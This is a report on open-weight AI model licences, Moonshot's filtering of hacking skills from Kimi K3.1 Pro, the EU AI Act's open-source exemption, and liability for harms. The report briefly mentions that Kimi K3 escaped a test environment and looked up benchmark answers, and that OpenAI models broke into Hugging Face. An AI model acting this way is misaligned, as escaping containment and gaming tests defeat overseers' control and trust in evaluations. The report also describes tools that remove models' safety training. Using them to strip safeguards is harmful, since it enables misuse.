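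Critics also find the terms vague. AMD forbids content "depicting violent or sexually explicit content", which, read literally, rules out a war novel or a history lesson about the Somme. It also bans "any potentially harmful uses", and elsewhere defines harm to include reputational and financial damage. A journalist who uses the model to search leaked accounts for evidence of corruption intends to damage someone's reputation. AMD would be unlikely to object, but the text makes no exception, so the journalist has to rely on AMD's good sense.

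Chae and colleagues support use policies but concede that a longer list of banned uses doesn't help a developer that can't see what people do with their copies of the model.

Forbidding harmful uses can burden lawful users considerably. AMD forbids generating malware, with no exception for security testing. A company that wants to test its own network with realistic malware must find another model or break the licence, while a criminal can use AMD's model anyway. Bans on removing safeguards also affect lawful users. A researcher who wants to study how refusals work, or a novelist whose model won't write a murder, breaks Ergo's licence by using an altered copy. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training and calls that training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that the result is only "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals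 arise inside a model, said he felt torn about altered copies.

Better drafting can fix vague restrictions, and standard exceptions for fiction, journalism and security testing would remove many of the drawbacks. The objection that licensors cannot monitor use is harder to answer, because it follows from releasing the weights. Short lists of prohibited uses therefore look more defensible than long ones. A rule against publishing copies without safeguards can be enforced because other people can see and report violations, but a rule against relying on unchecked answers will go unenforced because it covers what people do in private.

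### Changing the model instead of the licence

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot instead removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and tried to keep general coding skills intact. Its aim, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

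Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which the model has to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. The scores appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
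| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3 and kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing and fixing it, so a developer that wants a strong coding model probably can't filter out most of its hacking ability.

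The comparison with DeepSeek matters more for Moonshot's stated aim. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that people could already download. With the removal, K3.1 Pro scored lower, so on this test at least, Moonshot did not give attackers a stronger tool than one they already had.

Filtering training data has one clear advantage over refusals and use clauses. Someone who removes a model's refusals gets abilities it already had, but an altered copy of K3.1 Pro still lacks whatever the filtered material would have taught it. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, Stokel-Walker had found an "unrestricted" version advertised on Hugging Face. A well-funded group could train the model in the missing skills, but with nearly 3 trillion parameters, that takes far more money and expertise than downloading an altered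 copy.

The measure also hampers defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. A hospital that uses K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in its records system gets the weaker model too. A use clause can at least allow defensive work and forbid attacks, even if only honest users follow it.

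Moonshot may have had other reasons for the decision. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online, which drew attention to its abilities. A week before the new model's announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. Anyone in the world can download open weights, so a Chinese developer would have to consider whether publishing a strong hacking model counted as an export.

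| Measure | Firms with lawyers | Careless users | People determined to ignore the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses in the licence | Mostly comply or choose another model | Seldom read them | Carry on |
| Refusals trained into the model | Sometimes lose lawful work | Run into them without reading anything | Download an altered copy |
| Removal of altered copies by a hub | Hardly notice | Are less likely to come across one | Look elsewhere |
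| Leaving material out of training | Lose some help with defence | Get a less capable hacking tool | Get a less capable hacking tool or choose another model |

The measures can be combined, and Amazon's licence partly depends on that, because a ban on bypassing safeguards is useful only if the model has good ones. Filtering also depends on what other developers do. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and will have an even better option if the next laboratory to publish a strong coding model does not filter out hacking material.

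## Checking whether a licence earns the EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, but waives three of these duties for models under a free and open-source licence. Apache 2.0 qualifies, while the licences for Llama 4, Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo do not, because they require large companies to get separate permission. Models that count as a systemic risk are not exempt under any licence.

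### The duties and who has them

The duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public hub places it on the market and makes the developer, rather than the hub, its provider, even if the download is free and the developer is in China or the United States.

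The guidelines also suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much, so nearly every well-known language model exceeds the threshold. The rules don't cover a model that can only transcribe speech, however much computing its training took.

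The table lists which duties remain, based on the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, and *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | No | Yes |
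| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | No | Yes |

The two copyright duties still apply because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or how the developer respected authors' rights. A developer must, for example, have a way to detect when rights holders have reserved their rights against automated copying of material on a website.

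The exemption covers only the rules for models. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on an Apache-licensed model still has to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, because Parliament and the member states postponed them this year in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package did not change the open-source exemption in Article 53.

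The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will follow its guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them will probably have to defend its view.

### Four questions in order

A developer can work through the conditions as four questions. It needs a yes to the first two and a no to the others.

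1. Does the licence let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model?
2. Has the developer published the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model?
3. Does the developer take money for any of those rights?
4. Does the model pose systemic risk?

The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, a requirement to get another licence above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. A developer may require users to credit it and keep its notices. It may also require modified versions to carry the same terms, as the GPL does. The developer may verify users before a download for safety reasons, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

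To earn the exemption, a provider must publish information on the model's usage as well as its weights. This information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product, such as instructions and tools. Weights uploaded under an Apache licence without a model card would therefore not qualify. The Commission doesn't require the training data or training code, so a model can earn the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

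**Money.** The European Commission counts more than a price for the model as payment. It includes licences that are free for academics but charge businesses or users above a certain scale, and support contracts that users must buy to get the model. Requiring personal data also counts, unless the developer uses it strictly for the model's security. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by using a download form that passes names to a sales team. Optional paid services don't count, so a developer can give away its weights and sell hosting or a premium version. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of business in EU law, don't count either.

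The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below the systemic-risk threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is much less capable than its training compute suggests, but according to the Commission's published Q&A on the Act, it generally can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safety measures. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument.

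Outsiders can roughly estimate training compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters that work on each token, then by the number of tokens in the training data. Cornelißen reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion work on each token. Ergo therefore uses about 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token and would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 30 trillion tokens. Large developers do train on that much text, and Amazon's later training of Ergo also counts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would need about 62 trillion tokens even if all its parameters worked on every token, so it is more likely to be below 10²⁵ operations.

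A small model can have a large training compute total if it learned from a bigger model's answers, because the European Commission counts the computing a developer used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. It does not count the computing used to train the bigger model.

### Four licences

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
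| Open to anyone to use, change and pass on | Yes | No: user threshold and EU exclusion | No: separate agreement for large sellers of model access | No: separate contract for large hosts |
| Usage information public | Depends on the release | Not decisive | Probably | Probably |
| Money taken | No | Arguable | Probably | Arguable |
| Systemic risk | Depends on the model | Not decisive | Probably | Possibly |
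| Exemption | Yes, without systemic risk | No | No | No |

The Commission accepts every condition that Apache 2.0 places on people who pass on copies. Its guidelines don't mention clauses like Apache's that end the patent licence of a user who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent, but the Commission is very unlikely to reject a standard open-source licence over that. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement is less certain to qualify, because its lawsuit clause is broader and ends the whole licence.

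A small change to Apache 2.0 can make a licence ineligible for the exemption. Liquid AI's *LFM License* keeps most of the Apache text but ends a company's commercial rights once its annual revenue exceeds $10 million. A developer who knew only that the licence was "Apache based" could easily expect the exemption to apply.

Llama 4's limit of 700 million monthly users is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. It doesn't matter how few companies are that large. IntuitionLabs lists limits of 100 million in Alibaba's older licence for Qwen2.5-72B and Tencent's Hunyuan licence, both of which fail for the same reason. Llama 4 would also fail because Meta withholds it from people and companies based in the EU.

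That exclusion also raises the question of whether Meta is the provider. If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU, including in products for sale there, the European Commission treats the company that puts the model into an EU product as the model's provider. Meta's exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain Llama, so Europeans can still use the model that way, and Meta probably remains the provider. MiniMax excludes the EU altogether for its video model H3, so an American firm that sold Europeans an editing program containing H3 could take on MiniMax's duties as well as breach the H3 licence. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that reached the market before 2 August 2025.

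The Kimi K3 licence uses a revenue threshold rather than a user threshold, but it requires a separate agreement for selling large-scale access to models, which fits the Commission's example of separate licences for specific uses. Moonshot could answer that Article 53 mentions only a licence that "allows for" access, use, modification and distribution, and that K3's allows all four to nearly everyone. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, make that reading difficult because they refer to users who can "freely" do these things and rule out payment for them. Moonshot's licence specifies no price, but its request for a share of large hosts' revenue looks like payment for use above a certain scale.

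The K2 licence has a much better claim to the exemption, because it adds only a display clause to the MIT text and the Commission accepts terms that ensure attribution. The licensee needs no further permission and pays nothing, although a duty triggered by the number of users could be seen as a restriction based on scale.

Ergo does not qualify for the exemption because of its licence's clause on large hosts. It is less clear whether Amazon takes money for the model, since nothing suggests that it has asked for a share of revenue as Moonshot has. Amazon's announcement calls Ergo a "fully open-weights model", which is accurate but has no effect under the Act. The announcement also compares Ergo with other models in detail, and the download page includes code for running it, so Ergo would probably meet the condition on published information.

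### Limits on harmful uses

Even if the host clause were removed from Ergo's licence, its use policy might still disqualify it, and that is harder to judge. The European Commission's guidelines are not entirely consistent about restrictions on use. In one passage, the Commission says a licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond attribution and keeping the same terms. In another, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that limit uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These limits have to be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not single out groups of users unfairly.

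A ban on attacking other people's computer systems should pass the Commission's test, as should BLOOM's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Ergo's requirement of human oversight in decisions about credit or employment also has a good chance, because it protects fundamental rights and still allows the model to be used for those decisions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) would reject all three restrictions, so a model can be open source under the Commission's criteria but not under OSI's.

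AMD's ban on "any potentially harmful uses" is probably not specific enough. Meta's ban on military use is hard to call non-discriminatory, because Meta has exempted American agencies and their contractors. Ergo's policy also forbids bypassing the model's safeguards and, as Cornelißen mentions, using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. The first of these bans restricts modification, which the Commission understands as a right to make changes without restrictions. A developer could defend either ban as a security measure, but the passage on safety terms covers only "applications or domains", and neither ban really concerns use in a particular field.

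A developer relying on a use policy of this kind would be wise to write the technical documentation anyway. It costs little compared with training a model, and the developer will need it if the Commission decides that the licence does not qualify for the exemption.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Most people who fine-tune a model don't become its provider. The European Commission says someone becomes the provider only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

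Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, with 100 billion parameters working on each token. By the rule of thumb above, that takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A law firm that trains the model further on 80 billion tokens of legal text uses 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.8% of the original training compute. The firm would become the provider only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take more than 3.3 trillion tokens.

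The Commission uses fixed lines if the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure. The same fine-tune then has different results:

| What the firm knows | Line for becoming the provider | Result for 4.8 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ | Not the provider |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² | Provider |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Not the provider |

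If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold for an ordinary model is sixty times lower. This should seldom happen with open weights, because anyone can count the parameters and usually make a reasonable guess at the amount of training text. A modifier near the fixed threshold should keep a written record of the estimate.

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare case of a modified model well above the threshold at which the modifier becomes a provider. By Cursor's figure, the modification used about three times as much computing as the Kimi K2.5 base. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose, which is likely for a model that writes code and answers questions about it, its developer Anysphere became its provider when it offered the model in the EU. Anysphere cannot claim the open-source exemption because it keeps the weights private.

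According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the changes and the new training data. A modifier who publishes the result under Apache 2.0 can use the exemption too, but only if the base model's licence permits Apache terms, which K3's licence does not. If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has the full set of duties, including notification.

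The compute test misses some important changes, because removing a model's safeguards or merging two models takes very little computing. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone who removes safeguards as the provider on the ground that the systemic risk has changed, but it has not said that it would. It holds people responsible for large modifications because the original developer can't foresee them, which suggests that it expects developers to foresee smaller ones. If so, the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk has to assume from the start that people will publish copies without safeguards.

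### Rewarding openness or loosening oversight

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office expected them to have already checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written the documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so it has an interest in stressing the need for a representative. There appears to be no public decision on the open-source exemption yet.

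The argument for the exemption is that open models need less paperwork because anyone can inspect and test published weights, while a regulator looking at a closed model has to ask the developer. The European Commission adds that open models help research and economic growth in the EU. Documentation is also hardest to afford for those who earn least from a model, such as a university group or a small firm outside Europe that would have to pay a representative. The monetisation rule denies the exemption to companies that charge a licence fee, and the largest models are excluded because of systemic risk.

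The case against the exemption is that weights don't show how a developer trained and tested the model, what the tests found or how much energy the training used, which the documentation would. Companies building on the model lose most, because they need this information to meet their own duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, describes a new channel through which these companies can complain to the AI Office if a provider's documentation falls short. They have no grounds for such a complaint if the provider was exempt from writing the documentation.

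Many European companies are in this position or could be soon. Huxiu reports that they are moving some of their work to Chinese open-weight models, partly because of cost and partly because Washington briefly cut off access to one of Anthropic's models in June. Siemens has agreed to build Qwen models into its product-design software. A company of that size can get the information by contract, but a small firm that downloads Qwen3.8-27B can't. If the model is exempt, Alibaba also needs no representative in the EU for the firm or the regulator to contact.

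Developers of exempt models still have to cooperate with the Commission, which can demand information and run its own evaluations. But those powers depend on officials knowing what to investigate, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that begins with technical talks and moves to formal powers if the talks fail. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

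The exemption looks too small to change how large developers license their models. Moonshot would have to give up its claim on big hosts' revenue to qualify, and would gain nothing if K3 has systemic risk. The exemption matters more for mid-sized models, whose developers might otherwise add a revenue clause like Liquid AI's that will rarely earn anything.

Companies downstream do lose information under the exemption, but the Commission can reduce that loss without changing the Act. An exempt developer must already publish the model's capabilities and limitations. The AI Office could refuse the exemption to developers who publish only general warnings like those Chae and colleagues found on many model pages.

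## Working out who is liable for harm

A model's licence makes little difference to whether an injured person can claim compensation, because that person never accepted it, but it strongly affects which company pays. Laboratories that give away weights nearly always disclaim liability to anyone who uses them, so a company that builds a product on free weights usually has to bear the cost of an injury itself. New EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 make claims over software easier, but they exclude some free and open-source software, and it is unclear which open-weight models the exclusion covers.

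### An injured patient

Suppose a laboratory that also sells cloud services publishes a general-purpose model under Apache 2.0 in January 2027. A firm with twelve employees fine-tunes it on medical texts and charges a software company a yearly fee for the result. The software company builds that version into a program that answers patients' questions, pays a hosting company to run the model, and sells the program to a clinic. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the program what to take for a sore knee. It recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The patient is hospitalised and suffers losses of €600,000.

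The patient has dealt only with the clinic. In the nineteenth century this would have ruled out most claims against the other companies, because courts generally let people sue over a faulty product only if they had a contract with its seller. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, credits *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) with breaking that rule. The owner had bought the car from a dealer, and one of its wheels collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but the court held that Buick should have inspected it. The software company is in much the same position, because it sold a product containing somebody else's part.

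Today the harder problem is dividing responsibility among the many companies involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says open models make this "even thornier".

| Party | What the patient can claim | What the Apache licence changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Damages for careless treatment | Nothing |
| Software company | Damages for a defective product or for negligence | Nothing for the patient, but the company will struggle to recover from the laboratory |
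| Host | Less, unless it altered the model or ran the wrong version | Nothing for the patient |
| Fine-tuning firm | Damages if its version was defective or it was careless | Nothing for the patient, but the firm will struggle to recover from the laboratory |
| Laboratory | Damages for negligence and, in the EU, possibly for a defective product | May take the model outside the EU's product rules if the release wasn't commercial |

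### Disclaimers and indemnities

Apache 2.0's disclaimers limit what a licensee can claim from the contributors. The patient never took a copy of the model, so the disclaimers don't apply. Even a company that can rely on a disclaimer may get little help from it at trial. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, write that before an American jury such terms "fade into the background", while jurors hear what the company knew and what it chose to do.

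The disclaimers do apply to the software company. Suppose it pays the patient €600,000, and half the fault lay in the laboratory's original model, which already confused common drugs. Without a disclaimer, the software company could ask the laboratory for €300,000, but because it accepted the model "as is", it will normally get nothing. It could instead claim against the fine-tuning firm, which charged a fee and may have promised something in return, but a firm of twelve people probably can't pay that much unless it has insurance.

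A company that buys access to a model through an API can instead ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its costs if someone else brings a claim against it. Cooley warns that a company that runs the weights itself may have no such protection. The indemnities that large AI companies advertise have mostly covered copyright claims, and a copyright indemnity would pay nothing here. If the host had agreed to cover injury claims up to €250,000, the software company would still have to pay €350,000.

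A licence can also require the user to indemnify the developer. If the laboratory had used NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement instead of Apache 2.0, the software company might have to pay the laboratory's costs as well as its own. The patient's claim would be the same under all these arrangements.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The old rules still govern earlier products, which probably include Amazon's Ergo, released eight days before that date. But a program that first goes on sale in 2027 falls under the new rules even if it contains an older model.

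The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The rules cover death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. They don't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a person wrongly refused a loan by a faulty model would have to bring a claim under a different law.

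The directive makes it easier to prove a defect in a language model, which would otherwise be difficult. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Open weights also help, because the patient's expert can ask the same model the same question and see how often it recommends ibuprofen.

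The software company could argue that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, but this argument will probably fail. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product just because a column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. That case concerned printed text under the old rules, whereas a program that takes one patient's question and produces a treatment recommendation looks much more like a faulty device.

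Each company has a different position under the directive:

- **The software company** is the manufacturer of the program and answers for every component it built in, including free ones. Software that gives patients individual treatment advice generally counts as a medical device in the EU. If the company had ignored the safety rules for such devices, the court would presume a defect.
- **The fine-tuning firm** is a manufacturer because it developed the medical version and sold it.
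- **The host** provides a service without which the program can't answer, so the patient could treat it as the supplier of a component. The claim is stronger if the host compressed the model to save money and made it less accurate. A host that sells the model under its own brand takes on a manufacturer's liability.
- **The clinic** makes no software, so the patient would sue it under ordinary medical law. A clinic that built its own assistant from downloaded weights would be a manufacturer, because the directive includes those who make a product for their own use.
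- **The laboratory** may be liable as the maker of a defective component, provided that its release was commercial.

A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product also counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and increases the danger or creates a new one. The test does not depend on the computing power used, so a fine-tune too small to make the firm a provider under the AI Act can still make it liable to the patient.

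A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes didn't affect. This defence works better for a repaired lawnmower than for a model, because fine-tuning can change every weight. The firm would have to run the original model and show that it gave the same dangerous advice.

In its defence, the laboratory can also try to prove that the defect probably arose later, during fine-tuning, or came from the design of the program. It can try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may not allow that defence. It could also argue that weights on their own are information, like the "mere source code" that the European Union says is not a product. The counterargument is that weights, like software, cause harm by running.

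If several companies are liable, the patient can collect the whole €600,000 from any of them, and no contract can reduce that claim. National law governs how the companies then divide the cost among themselves, and their contracts affect the split. The directive expressly lets a very small or small software maker agree with its customer that the customer won't recover such costs from it. The fine-tuning firm could have included that term in its contract. The directive has no such provision for larger companies, so the software company might argue that a big laboratory can't rely on Apache's disclaimer. The outcome is likely to vary between countries.

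### Free releases by cloud companies

The directive exempts free and open-source software when people develop or supply it non-commercially. The European Union describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, copy, change and distribute it. Kimi K3 and Llama 4 don't meet that description because of the thresholds in their licences. A university that published a small model under Apache 2.0 would probably be exempt, though a strict court could ask whether weights without the training code count as shared source. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a product, only the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects.

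The position is less clear when a company gives a model away and sells cloud services, as Alibaba does with its smaller Qwen models. The directive's introductory notes partly support Alibaba. They treat free software placed in an open repository as outside the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity, such as charging a price or collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Alibaba does neither when someone downloads the weights, and the user can run them on a competitor's servers.

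But the directive also covers products that a business supplies for free, for instance in a sponsoring campaign. A cloud company that publishes a model partly to attract customers to its paid version does something similar.

The closest guidance concerns another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. According to the European Commission, that act also covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance counts earning money from services through the software as commercial. The guidance doesn't bind a court in a product liability case, but a judge would have good reason to apply the same test because the two laws use nearly the same words.

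Courts will probably treat the release of a free model as commercial if the laboratory also sells hosted access to it. The argument for that view is weaker if the company sells only unrelated services and earns no identifiable income from the model.

The result can differ from the one under the AI Act, where a developer can offer optional paid services without losing its open-source exemption. *Open source and AI*, a comparison of the EU's rules by the French consultancy inno3, notes that one law can exempt a developer whom another covers. Alibaba could be exempt from giving regulators technical documentation for Qwen3.8-27B and still have to compensate a patient. The AI Act exemption may also remove a possible defendant. The directive lets injured people sue a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, but the AI Act doesn't require an exempt developer to appoint one.

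If the laboratory's release were not commercial, the patient could still sue the laboratory under national law, but would have to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims and withdrew it in 2025. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, who also wants new legislation, discusses with Jahangir how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but a fine doesn't compensate the patient.

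### Negligence in the United States

If the clinic were in Ohio, the patient could sue any of the companies for negligence. The patient would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that in principle everyone has this duty under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so it already applies to a firm that modifies a model. It also suggests that lawmakers could spell out how the duty works for such firms.

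Foreseeability is difficult to apply to a language model. *Acting with AI*, a 2026 paper on liability for AI agents, argues that a developer can't predict which false answer a model will give to a new question, and that courts would apply the test retroactively, as a "legal fiction". This is too pessimistic about the patient's case, because courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The laboratory couldn't have predicted this answer to this patient, but it could easily have predicted that its model would sometimes give wrong advice about common drugs.

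The paper's second point is stronger. Foreseeability establishes that several companies owed some care, but not how to divide the fault among them. The laboratory could have tested the model on drug interactions, the fine-tuning firm could have tested its medical version, and the software company could have required a nurse to check the answers. Many American states make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, or limit when one must pay for the others. Under such rules, if a jury assigned 40% of the blame to a bankrupt fine-tuning firm, the patient might never receive that share of the damages.

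A company has a better defence if somebody else deliberately caused the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A laboratory that only published weights could make that argument more easily, because it never sees users' conversations. A claim against the laboratory would have to concern the release itself, for example that it published the model despite tests showing that the model readily helped people plan attacks. These arguments don't help much in the patient's case, because asking a health program about a sore knee is what the software company expected people to do.

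### AI models as products in American courts

In most states, a patient who can show that a product was defective doesn't have to prove negligence, but American courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that strict liability didn't apply because software is not a tangible good. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

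That title somewhat overstates the ruling. The court let the claim go ahead where it concerned the app's design, not the ideas in the conversations. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* concludes that the product question remained open, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

*Garcia* matters to laboratories because the family also sued Google as a component maker, on the theory that its language models were part of the app. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses that claim and argues that the rulings show existing law is flexible enough for AI. But a component supplier is usually liable only if the component was itself defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A laboratory that published its weights and never spoke to the software company took no part in building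 the model into the product. The patient would have to show that the general-purpose model was defective before anyone turned it into a medical adviser, which is much harder.

Plaintiffs in other cases are testing similar theories against hosted chatbots. National Law Review describes a consolidated action in California whose plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without enough testing of its effect on mental health. In another suit, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). *Suicides, settlements and unresolved chatbot issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes the view that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces as speech, and that most of these claims would therefore fail.

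The real case most like the injured patient's began in July 2026. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment before a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Here too, the defendant runs the model itself. No American court appears to have decided whether the developer of downloadable weights is liable for an injury.

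### Bills in Congress

Several bills would answer parts of the question, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026:

- **The AI LEAD Act**, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would make developers liable for design defects, missing warnings and broken express warranties, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The patient could then sue the laboratory without first winning the argument about whether a model is a product.
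- **The RISE Act**, also from 2025, would protect developers of tools that professionals use, in return for openness about training data and testing, as VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains. It might protect the laboratory if a doctor had read the program's advice and passed it on. It fits less well here, because the program spoke to the patient directly.
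- **The Trump America AI Act**, a discussion draft, would require developers and the companies that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- **A separate Senate draft** also contains a duty of care and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. Tort law is mostly state law, so the patient's rights could depend on how far the override extends.
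- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The patient is such a third party, although the draft focuses on harm caused by AI agents.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers only hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), so it wouldn't help the patient.

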